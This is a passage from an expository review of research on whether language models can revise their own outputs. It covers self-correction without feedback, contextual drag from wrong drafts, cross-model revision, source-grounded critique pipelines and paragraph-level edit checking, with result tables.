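*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the same year as Self-Refine, reported that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when they reconsidered them without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, add that some of the gains in early papers depended on an oracle, a signal based on the correct answers that indicates whether the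 model is right. With an oracle, the model doesn't have to detect its own errors, and a loop that stops at the first correct answer can't replace it with a wrong one. The models of 2023 have long been superseded, but the finding has prompted a general explanation and many newer tests.

### What rereading can add

The explanation starts from the information available to the reviser. Suppose a model answers a question and then reviews its own answer. Let x be the question, y₀ the draft and T the true answer. Let θ be the model's weights, the numbers set in training that hold whatever the model knows. The argument then has four steps:

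1. The model makes y₀ from x, θ and random choices among likely tokens.
2. The random choices have no connection with T. For a reader that already has x and θ, the draft therefore carries no new information about T.
3. The same model revises using x, θ, y₀ and more random choices, with no source, search result or other feedback.
4. The reviser is therefore as uncertain about T as it was without the draft.

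In symbols, H(T | x, θ, y₀) = H(T | x, θ), where H is uncertainty in bits and the terms after the bar are what the reader already has. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about whatever the data describe. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) use a version of this argument in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* to explain why language models revise badly.

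The argument fails at step 2 if a different model revises the draft, because that model's weights hold different knowledge. The draft can then contain both facts that the reviser never learned and mistakes that the writer made, and the reviser has to tell them apart.

Even for a single model, the equation describes a reader with unlimited computing power, which would extract everything from x and θ at once. Such a reader would have no uncertainty about whether 8,051 is prime, because the number determines the answer. A model's quick reply may be "yes", and a second attempt may find that 8,051 is 83 × 97. If a draft already contains those factors, one multiplication confirms them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute, and show that computation can create information in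 this sense. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar case for the data that models learn from.

Rereading a draft gives the reviser no new evidence, but it can still help a model that missed something the first time. The lack of new evidence is also no reason to expect revision to make answers worse, since an ideal reader would ignore a useless draft.

### Models and people under the same conditions

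Tao and colleagues tested revision in July 2026 by giving models and people the same two-step task. Each first answered a question. In the second step, they saw the question again with an earlier answer and could keep or change it. There were three sets of questions:

- **Film ratings:** work out from each of 908 reviews what rating the reviewer gave, from 1 to 10.
- **Mathematics:** choose which of four explanations best fits a given answer, for 709 questions.
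- **Order of events:** answer 250 questions about when things happened, with a language model marking the replies.

The people were non-expert online workers, usually four or five per question. The table shows scores before and after revision. The film error is the average squared difference from the true rating, so a guess that is off by two points counts as 4.

| | Film ratings (error) | Mathematics (% correct) | Order of events (% correct) |
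|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| Average person | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

Revision increased all five models' error on film ratings, by 5.1% to 29.2%, and changed their mathematics scores little. People improved on every task. They had more room to improve on film ratings, where they started with the largest error, but on mathematics they started level with Claude and gained five points, while Claude lost 1.4.

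The human results show that a lack of new information can't be the whole reason the models failed, because the people had no new information in the second step either. Perhaps people made better use of a second chance to think, a factor the information argument leaves out.

A second pass might also do no more than a fresh attempt. To test this, Tao and colleagues had the models repeat each task ten times with their first answer in the prompt and ten times without it. On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse with the first answer included. On mathematics, Claude did worse and the other four showed no clear difference. On the order of events, Claude improved from 53.0% to 54.8% with the first answer in the prompt. Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly, but their table marks this gain as significant.

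Part of the harm came from the instructions. The prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's work and asked the reviser to agree or disagree, which may have encouraged changes. When a different prompt told the models to revise film ratings only if they could identify a specific error, they made far fewer changes and the loss shrank but did not disappear. Tao and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from each model drifting towards its usual answers. On the mathematics questions, the embeddings of the models' revised explanations moved closer to those of their typical fresh answers, while people's moved slightly away. But accuracy hardly changed on those questions, so this is only indirect evidence about the film ratings.

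All five models now have successors. An appendix reports results for two newer models, on the mathematics questions only. Both scored slightly lower after revision. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4%, a drop within the normal variation between runs, and GPT-5.2 went from 84.2% to 83.1%.

These tasks all have short answers that are right, wrong or measurably close. Applying the results to prose, where one text makes many claims, is an inference.

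### Detection and correction measured separately

The models had some ability to detect their errors. On the mathematics questions, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones. On film ratings, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.6, so they changed correct ratings almost as often as wrong ones.

On the mathematics questions, Tao and colleagues then used an oracle to tell the model whether its first answer was correct, so the model didn't have to detect errors itself. The oracle didn't reveal the right answer. A model that ruled out its rejected answer and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time.

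| Model | Wrong answers corrected after the oracle's signal |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |

Even when an oracle told the models whether each answer was correct, only two clearly beat guessing. Mistral and Llama did much worse, so they must often have repeated the rejected answer or picked another wrong one. Every model was still more accurate with the oracle than when revising without it, by 1.1 to 7.4 points, largely because the models kept 97% to 99.9% of the answers the oracle had confirmed.

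Correction rates also depend on the method. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), four models gave 393 wrong answers to mathematics problems. Self-Refine corrected 17.3% of them. The paper's own method, which checks the solution process, corrected 38.7%, still leaving most of the errors.

### Wrong drafts pull later attempts towards them

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that models can do worse after reading a wrong draft than with no draft at all. They tested 11 models on up to eight sets of reasoning problems, choosing problems that good open models solved only some of the time. The models attempted each problem with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two, under instructions to check each draft before writing a new solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics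 competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the competition problems. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less, though Cheng and colleagues could only afford to test them on mathematics.

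The models played the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each solution has a tree structure, so software can count how many changes turn one solution into another. After seeing a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions closer in structure to that draft than the ones they wrote without it. They seem to have reused parts of its approach even while trying to solve the puzzle anew.

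Even when the prompt stated that the draft was incorrect and warned against copying it, accuracy still fell substantially on every set of problems except one that mainly tests knowledge. When the models had themselves judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. In a loop that fed GPT-OSS-20B its own previous answer, accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote over separate attempts kept improving.

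Every draft in the main comparison was wrong, so this experiment doesn't measure the overall effect of revision. Correct drafts generally helped. A fairly effective remedy was to have the model plan its own strategy first, then keep only the draft steps that seemed correct and useful. With this method, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% on the HMMT 2025 problems, well above its score with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.8%, still below its score with no draft.

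### What a second model contributes

Many systems give the draft to a different model, and the result often improves. The improvement alone doesn't show that the reviser corrected the draft, because a stronger model could ignore the draft and answer the question itself. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated these possibilities in April with four conditions:

- **A:** the first model answers alone.
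- **B:** the second model revises that answer.
- **C:** the second model answers alone, without seeing a draft.
- **D:** the second model receives the same revision prompt as in B, but with an empty draft that has the right format and no useful content.

The total gain from revision then splits into three parts:

B − A = (C − A) + (D − C) + (B − D)

The effect of revision has three parts: *re-solving*, the gain from having the second model answer the question itself; the *scaffold* effect of the revision prompt and the draft's format; and the effect of the draft's *content*. In pair 1, GPT-5-mini revised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In pair 2, Gemini 3 Flash revised GPT-4o-mini. The science questions were multiple-choice, and the code problems came from programming contests.

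| | Science, pair 1 | Science, pair 2 | Code, pair 1 | Code, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first model alone | 61.6% | 33.3% | 50.6% | 28.5% |
| B: second model revises | 79.3% | 87.4% | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| C: second model alone | 76.3% | 89.9% | 61.1% | 43.1% |
| D: empty draft | 74.7% | 90.4% | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| Re-solving (C − A) | +14.6 | +56.6 | +10.5 | +14.6 |
| Scaffold (D − C) | −1.5 | +0.5 | +25.9 | +42.9 |
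| Content (B − D) | +4.5 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −7.9 |

In pair 2, Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.4% on science questions when it revised drafts that had scored 33.3%, and 89.9% when it never saw the drafts. The content effects on science were too small to distinguish from chance, so there is little sign that the content of the drafts helped it.

On code, both revisers did better with an empty program than with a weak draft, and for pair 1 the gap widened from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that a reviser keeps fragile choices from the draft, such as how it reads the input. This resembles contextual drag. The very large scaffold effect is harder to interpret because condition D adds both an empty program and an instruction to look carefully for errors, and the design cannot separate their effects.

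Ning and colleagues also swapped the models so that the weaker one revised the stronger one's drafts. GPT-4o-mini then lowered Gemini 3 Flash's science score from 89.9% to 57.6%. That was still well above the 34.3% GPT-4o-mini scored by itself, so the stronger drafts did help it. On code, however, the weaker revisers raised the scores by 5 to 8 points.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compared same-model and different-model revision. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which both now have successors, wrote programs for 116 contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code and was told to return the original if it was correct.

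| Writer | Reviser | Pass rate | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% → 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% → 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Revision by a different model therefore worked better for GPT-5.5's drafts but worse for Claude's. The reviser's ability seems to matter more than whether it also wrote the draft. Claude's revisions of GPT-5.5's programs passed about as often as programs Claude wrote alone, but the two-step process cost almost twice as much per problem.

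GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failed programs without any new information, which is good evidence against a strict reading of the information argument. Code is a favourable case, since a model can trace a program line by line and find where it goes wrong.

These results apply only partly to prose. A model can re-solve an exam question by generating one more answer, but doing the same for a report would mean researching the subject again, which a reviser without sources cannot do.

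### How often revisers spoil correct work

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often 29 open models spoil correct answers when revising. The tasks were reading questions, school mathematics and questions about cause and correlation. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Correct at first | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
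|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their errors, but the one with better first answers lost accuracy, as expected from the break-even calculation for fix and damage rates. In a comparison of five instructions on reading questions, all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and instructions that pushed the model to change its answer lowered it more. Zhang could check the figures against complete paired records for only two of the 82 combinations, and the study included no commercial frontier models. Revision can also damage correct answers when the model is given the evidence. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang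 and colleagues (2026) supplied the evidence for financial answers, and a general check-and-revise pass recovered 8.1% of the missing points but damaged 6.7% of the correct ones.

A system with a separate critic can also go wrong if the critic objects to something correct. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) tests whether models can reject such criticism. In one example, a patient used to take 15 mg of a drug and now takes 20 mg, and the draft recommends 25 mg. A rule requires the draft to name the previous dose, in case the patient has to return to it. The draft correctly names 20 mg, the dose before the proposed change. The critic insists on 15 mg because the patient's record lists that figure under "Previous Dose".

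Six models then judged whether the critic was right. They were run at different levels of reasoning effort, making 21 set-ups in all. Ekekezie used ten examples like this one, each in three versions, and ran each version 20 times per set-up.

| Draft and criticism | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Correct draft, mistaken criticism | 1,310 of 4,200 (31%) |
| Wrong draft, valid criticism with its reasoning | 178 of 4,200 (4%) |
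| Wrong draft, valid criticism without that reasoning | 895 of 4,200 (21%) |

Models varied widely around the 31% average. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accepted the mistaken criticism every time. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it every time at two settings, but Ekekezie had used that model to help write the examples. More reasoning helped some models greatly. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.16 without reasoning to 0.94 at its highest setting, on a score that gives equal weight to upholding correct drafts and accepting valid criticism. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 0.94 at both of its settings, and its lower setting cost about 5% as much per trial as GPT-5.2's highest.

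In about a third of the cases where a model sided with the mistaken critic, the model mentioned the correct reading of "previous" in its explanation but followed the label in the record anyway. None of the models wrote a revision, so the study shows only how often a reviser would have had a mistaken reason to spoil a correct draft. All ten examples involve the same kind of ambiguity, so 31% is not a general estimate. Still, a reviser required to act on every comment would have spoiled all the correct drafts.

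### When unaided revision works

Stav and colleagues report the most favourable recent results for revision without outside help. They expected it to work best where a model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. Their clearest case is a type of logic puzzle in which the solver must make every condition in a formula true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the conditions. They compared these puzzles with other tasks, including expert-level multiple-choice questions. The table gives accuracy before and after revision, with the percentage points gained from fixed answers and lost from spoiled ones in brackets.

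| Model | Logic puzzles | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 (+32.5, −2.1) | 9.5 → 12.5 (+9.0, −6.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 (+17.9, −0.0) | 11.0 → 13.5 (+11.0, −8.5) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 (+14.5, −0.4) | 13.5 → 20.0 (+15.0, −8.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 (+22.6, −0.4) | 16.5 → 23.5 (+15.5, −8.5) |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for puzzles, 2.5 for questions) | 97.0 → 100 (+3.0, −0.0) | 34.2 → 35.4 (+10.6, −9.3) |

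On the puzzles, the models fixed many errors and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. On the expert questions, all five models also scored higher after revision, but they changed far more correct answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 11% of the questions correctly, and its revisions made more than three quarters of those answers wrong. Its small net gain could be due to chance.

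The study has no condition in which the models tried again without the draft, so some of the gains may come from extra reasoning rather than revision. It also excludes long-form writing. If the pattern carries over to prose, a reviser that sees only the draft should correct percentages that don't add up to 100 more reliably than a wrong date.

Combining revision with voting can limit the damage from any one bad rewrite. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a model writes several solutions, criticises and repairs each one separately, and then takes a majority vote. The paper concludes that the repairs help beyond what the extra attempts contribute. Voting suits problems with a single final answer, but two drafts of a report rarely match closely enough to count as votes for the same answer.

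Developers can also train a model to revise. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method called SCoRe. After this training, a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 4.4 points from its first attempt to its second. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% before training. The share of answers that went from right to wrong changed much more, falling from 15.8% to 1.4%, so the model mainly learned not to change correct answers.

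Cheng and colleagues tried to remedy contextual drag by training GPT-OSS-20B to check a draft first, reuse it if it was correct and start afresh if it was not. With a wrong draft in the prompt, the model's score on one competition's problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had scored with no draft. On the following year's problems, the score rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts, which would be a serious fault in a fluency pass, where most of the draft is usually right.

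## Checking a rewrite against its sources

A reviser with a source document does not have to rely on memory to find and correct errors. If a draft says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 and the prompt includes a history of the bridge, the reviser can check the date against that history.

The source also gets round the information argument. Rereading the draft y₀ can't reduce a model's uncertainty about the true answer T, but a source s can:

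H(T | x, θ, y₀, s) ≤ H(T | x, θ)

The two sides are equal only when the source adds nothing about T to what the question and the model's weights already determine.

The task also changes from judging whether a claim is true to judging whether the source supports it. This test rejects true claims that the source never mentions and accepts false claims copied accurately from it. Most of the gains below are in faithfulness to the source.

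The evidence can also come from tools. In CRITIC, an earlier method from Gou and colleagues (2024), a model uses tools such as a search engine to criticise its output, then revises the output based on what it finds.

### Detect, critique, refine

Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, split the correction of summaries into three steps:

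1. Software divides the summary into sentences. MiniCheck, a small model trained for the purpose, marks each sentence that the source document does not support. If it marks none, the summary stays as it is.
2. A critic model takes each marked sentence, names the faulty phrase, explains the error and suggests a fix.
3. A reviser receives the document, the summary and the criticism, with an instruction to edit as little as possible.

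Tests of the method used 267 short summaries of media interviews and 272 summaries that chatbot users had requested. The next table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of summaries that passed MiniCheck. All three models have long been superseded.

| Critic and reviser | Interviews, no critique | Interviews, with critique | Chat requests, no critique | Chat requests, with critique |
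|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained for the task | 8.2 | 19.1 | 5.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained for the task | 7.5 | 22.1 | 4.4 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4 | 17.2 | 19.9 | 5.5 | 22.8 |

Revisers did much better when given an explanation and a suggested fix than when told only that the summary contained an error. The size of the gains is less certain, because MiniCheck both selected the sentences to correct and scored the results. A GPT-4 judge found less change, scoring GPT-4's revisions of the interview summaries higher than the originals in 21% of cases, lower in 2% and the same in the rest.

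Screening sentences with a separate error detector, MiniCheck, improved the results of weak critics but worsened those of a strong one. Without the detector, the trained Llama critics reported no error in 99% of the sentences where people had found one. With it, they identified the same error as the human annotator 58% of the time. GPT-4 matched the annotator in 76% of cases without the detector but only 61% with it, because it never received the faulty sentences that MiniCheck had passed.

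Correcting the facts can still remove content. In tests by Yun and colleagues, a correction method called DCR made summaries less complete.

### Which steps gain from a second model?

*MAMM-REFINE* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the three steps but gave each one to a pair of agents. A pair could be two copies of GPT-4o, two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of each. To detect errors, the agents judged each sentence, then read each other's reasons and judged it again until they agreed or reached ten rounds. For the critique and the rewrite, each agent wrote its own version and the pair chose the better one.

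| Step and measure | Best single model | Best pair of copies | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors, interviews (balanced accuracy) | 72.7 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Detecting errors, meetings (balanced accuracy) | 77.7 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| Critique (same error as a person found) | 68.3 | 69.5 | 68.9 |
| Rewriting (MiniCheck score) | 84.6 | 84.9 | 83.4 |

Mixing models helped most with detecting errors, because two different models are less likely to overlook the same error. Adding a second copy of the same model did not improve detection. For critique and rewriting, two copies of one model did slightly better than a mixed pair, but the differences were too small to mean much. The final system therefore used a mixed pair to detect errors, two copies of Claude to critique and two copies of GPT-4o to rewrite.

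The next table gives average MiniCheck scores for three sets of summaries and for 100 long answers to questions.

| Version | Interviews | Meetings | Chat requests | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o rewrites from the source in one step | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 | – |
| One GPT-4o for all three steps | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| MAMM-Refine | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 |

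MAMM-Refine raised the scores by 3.9 to 8.0 points, although the smallest gain, on the chat requests, was not statistically significant by this measure. A single GPT-4o that went through the three steps achieved 60% to 85% of each gain, so most of the benefit came from dividing the task rather than from adding models. As the second row shows, GPT-4o made two of the three sets of summaries less faithful when it had the source in its prompt but no separate detection and critique steps.

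Detection also contributed least to the final result. When Wan and colleagues left it out and had the system criticise every summary, the scores fell by only 0.7 points on each set. Their measures check whether the source supports the summary's claims but not how much of the source the summary covers, so some of the gain could have come from deleting doubtful claims.

### Self-criticism with the source in the prompt

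Self-criticism can do harm even when the model has the evidence. In *Self-Refine Fails for Grounded RAG at Small Scale*, a working draft from April, Ngam (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. The ALCE-ASQA question set supplied five mostly relevant passages per question, while GaRAGe supplied 15, many of them irrelevant. The model answered 300 questions from each set three times.

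In Self-Refine, the model criticised and rewrote each answer with the passages still in the prompt. Citation precision, the share of citations whose passage supports the sentence, fell by 9.37 points on ALCE-ASQA, but a similar measure rose by 2.37 points on GaRAGe. The model's criticism tended to be that answers should be more thorough, so the rewrites were 39% longer, and much of the new material came from the model's memory. On GaRAGe, rewrites had an average of 1.7 more citations, 0.47 of which pointed to irrelevant passages.

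Ngam compared this with a much simpler method. Software calculates how many of the answer's content words (leaving out words such as "the" and "of") occur in the passages:

overlap = content words found in any passage ÷ all content words in the answer

The model rewrites the 40% of answers with the lowest overlap after receiving the same comment on each, that the answer "appears to rely on memory rather than the documents". The other answers are supposed to stay unchanged. The table shows the differences in citation precision, in points.

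| Comparison | ALCE-ASQA | GaRAGe |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine against the first answer | −9.37 | +2.37 |
| Overlap method against the first answer | +2.08 (not significant) | +7.09 |
| Overlap method against Self-Refine | +11.45 | +4.72 |

The overlap method clearly did better than Self-Refine, but the trigger may not be the reason. On GaRAGe, answers above the threshold improved by 6.74 points, nearly as much as the 7.61 points for answers below it. Answers above the threshold could not have improved if they were left unchanged, so either they were rewritten too or the experiment compared separately generated answers. The fixed comment may therefore explain more of the improvement than the trigger does.

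The overlap method also tended to shorten answers, so some of the gain may come from making fewer claims. On GaRAGe, the average length fell from 1,594 characters to 1,284. In nine ALCE-ASQA answers where the method did worse than no revision, Ngam found no new unsupported material, but some answers had lost facts or denied evidence that was in the passages.

Word overlap is a crude test of support because it can miss a change in certainty. "The longer opening times caused the increase" would score 100% against a source containing the sentence "The longer opening times may have caused the increase." It is unclear whether the gains extend to other models. In a follow-up, Ngam used the same fixed comment with a more complex trigger, and the rewrites beat the first answers on Qwen3-4B but not on Llama-3.2-3B. Each test had fewer than 25 answers.

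Even accurate feedback can lead to unsupported text if it doesn't include its source. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) tested feedback about facts missing from an answer. When the feedback contained the text of those facts, sentence precision, which measures how well the documents support the answer's sentences, fell from 0.703 to 0.413. The reviser repeated statements that it could not attribute to any document. When the feedback instead pointed to the documents containing the facts, precision fell by only 0.031, which could be due to chance. A critic should therefore tell the reviser where the evidence is as well as what is missing.

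### Summaries revised after self-evaluation

In *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model rates its own summaries against the source, scoring clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 5 with a short reason for each score. If any score is below 4, the model rewrites the summary using this feedback, up to three times. The system returns the version whose lowest score is highest.

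Most summaries hardly changed, and no average rose by more than 0.5%. Among summaries that started with a low score, accuracy rose by up to 33% and coverage by up to 39%, but this group was probably very small. For CNN news articles, average accuracy rose by about 0.02 points overall and by 1.05 points in the low-scoring group, which implies that the group was roughly 2% of the total. The scores also appear to come from the model's own evaluations. Since the system keeps whichever version its evaluator rates best, this selection alone would raise the scores somewhat.

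Graduate students then compared the first and revised summaries of 90 documents without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised summary 89% of the time overall, 97% for coverage, 62% for accuracy and 46% for clarity. These results are hard to reconcile with the automatic ones. If the system had revised only low-scoring summaries, most pairs would have been identical, so it may have revised the summaries in this test regardless of their scores. The preferences suggest that the loop is better at adding missing content than at making text clearer.

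The source also has to be short enough for the evaluator to use. Nguyen and colleagues compared LLM evaluators' scores with human ratings on government reports averaging about 27,000 words. For coverage, the best of six set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.02 with the human ratings, against 0.58 for a version of SummaC, the older entailment-based measure. A system that checks a long report should therefore look up the passage behind each claim instead of giving the model every source and asking for one overall judgment.

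### Restricting the reviser

In all these methods, the reviser still writes a complete new text, so it can damage sentences that nobody criticised. Developers can reduce this risk with three restrictions.

With an *edit list*, the reviser returns entries such as "replace paragraph 12 with this text", and ordinary software applies them without changing the other paragraphs.

*Locked content* is material that the reviser may not change, such as numbers and citations. Software can replace each locked item with a placeholder before the rewrite and restore it afterwards, or it can give the reviser the normal text and reject any rewrite whose numbers or citations differ from the original's. The second method lets the reviser read the sentences as a reader would, but some rewrites have to be discarded.

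In *edit-by-edit acceptance*, a checker compares each edit with the text it replaces and accepts the edit only if it finds the same claims, stated equally strongly, in both.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, combined all three in November. They were studying programs that predict whether a conference will accept a paper, and needed rewrites that changed only the presentation. Their procedure for polishing a paper works like this:

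1. Software numbers the paragraphs, and GPT-6-Luna receives the whole paper.
2. GPT-6-Luna returns new versions of the paragraphs it wants to change. Its instructions tell it to keep every number, citation and hedge, never to present an aim as an achievement, and not to move material between paragraphs.
3. Software extracts the numbers, equations, citations and cross-references from each paragraph and its replacement. Any difference leads to rejection. The software also protects headings and tables.
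4. A second model, GPT-6.1-Sol, compares the two versions and checks that the claims, their strength, their scope and their attribution are the same.
5. Software inserts the accepted paragraphs. Where a rewrite failed either check, the original paragraph stays.

The polishing pass proposed 4,616 new paragraphs for 128 papers. The software check passed 92.9% of them, and 74.8% passed both checks. The other 18.1% kept every number and citation but failed the check on meaning, even though GPT-6-Luna was explicitly told not to change the meaning. Some of these failures may have been false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked a sample from the whole study, and GPT-6.1-Sol had rejected about 13% of the items that Claude accepted.

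In a pilot, Yang and Wang checked rewrites of whole papers, and none of the 28 passed. The failures included changed hedges and aims presented as achievements. This doesn't show that a model writes worse when it rewrites a whole paper, because a paper passes only if every paragraph does. If each of 36 paragraphs has a 74.8% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that all of them pass is about 1 in 35,000. Checking each paragraph separately lets the system keep the good rewrites and discard the rest.

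### One paragraph and two rewrites

The same procedure can be applied to an invented paragraph about the Harwick library, this time with citations:

> Library visits had been falling since 2011 but rose 12% in the first year after the reopening (source A). The increase may have resulted from the longer opening hours (source B). A council survey of 300 visitors, which did not include children, found that most had come to borrow books (source A).

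Suppose the reviser first proposes this replacement:

> Visits to the library had been falling since 2011, but longer opening times (source B) raised them by 12% in the first year after it reopened (source A). The council surveyed 300 visitors, and most had come to borrow books (source A).

A second attempt reads:

> Visits to the library had been falling since 2011 but rose by 12% in the first year after it reopened (source A). The longer opening hours may have caused the increase (source B). The council surveyed 300 visitors, excluding children, and most had come to borrow books (source A).

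| Check | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers: 2011, 12%, 300 | Same | Same |
| Citations: A twice, B once | Same | Same |
| Cause of the increase | Stronger: "may have" is missing | Same |
| Scope of the survey | Children no longer mentioned | Same |
| Decision | Reject | Accept |

The first rewrite passes the software check because neither fault involves a number or a citation, so a system that only locked content would have accepted it.

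Rejecting a rewrite keeps the clumsy original, even where the rewrite had improved sentences without changing their claims. Checking each sentence separately would save more of these improvements, but an accurate sentence can still no longer fit the one before it. Edits approved separately can also conflict with each other. Yang and Wang combined up to eight accepted paragraphs at a time and checked 708 of the resulting papers as wholes, and 25 failed.

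### What the checker can miss

The software check compares how often each item appears, but not where it appears. If a rewrite swapped a citation of source A with one of source B, or changed "from 12% to 21%" to "from 21% to 12%", the counts would stay the same and only the model check could catch the mistake.

Comparing the rewrite with the draft also can't reveal errors that were already in the draft. If the draft wrongly says the bridge opened in 1923, a lock on numbers preserves the error, and a citation that never supported its claim stays too. The draft therefore has to be corrected against the sources before the locked fluency pass. *FineRef* (2026) describes a way to train a model to find and correct citations in its own answers that don't match the passage or are irrelevant to the question.

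The model check is harder to assess. In Yang and Wang's study, GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 20 edits in which they had deliberately changed a claim, a hedge, an attribution or an aim but kept the numbers the same. One author also read 20 accepted paragraph edits and found nothing wrong. With a sample that small, up to 13.9% of accepted edits could still be faulty.

The second checker, Claude Opus 5.5, disputed 30 of 1,002 items that GPT-6.1-Sol had accepted. One researcher judged 13 of those 30 invalid, including five that changed a claim and three that made a claim stronger or weaker. Those eight are 0.8% of the items rechecked. At that rate, a typical polished paper, with about 27 accepted paragraphs, would have about a 20% chance of containing at least one such change. The risk could be higher, because nobody knows how many errors both models missed.

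One of the study's published examples of an accepted edit arguably changes the meaning. The original paragraph describes certain mathematical values as bounded, with "no extremely large/small values to distort optimization". In the rewrite, the values are bounded "so that extremely large or small values do not distort optimization". The original rules out extreme values, but a reader of the rewrite might think they can occur without distorting optimization.

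### What the extra calls cost

The cost depends mostly on how much text the checker has to read again. Take a report of 10,000 tokens with 40 paragraphs of 250 tokens each, all of them rewritten:

| Way of checking | Tokens the checker reads |
|---|---|
| One call with the report and both versions of every paragraph | 30,000 |
| One call per paragraph, with only the two versions | 20,000 |
| One call per paragraph, with the full report each time | 420,000 |

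The first design is closest to Yang and Wang's, and the second is cheapest but leaves out the context. These figures exclude the checker's reasoning, which can be long, and the cost of writing paragraphs that it then rejects.

Checking a rewrite against its sources adds model calls. In the method of Wadhwa and colleagues, a ten-sentence summary with three marked sentences needs ten runs of the small detector, three critiques and one rewrite. MAMM-Refine uses at least two agents for each step and makes more calls when they disagree. For the overlap method, the shorter version of *Self-Refine Fails for Grounded RAG at Small Scale* (2026) puts the average computation at 3.4 times that of a single answer, while figures in Ngam's extended version imply about 2.2 times.

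### Which restrictions have been tested?

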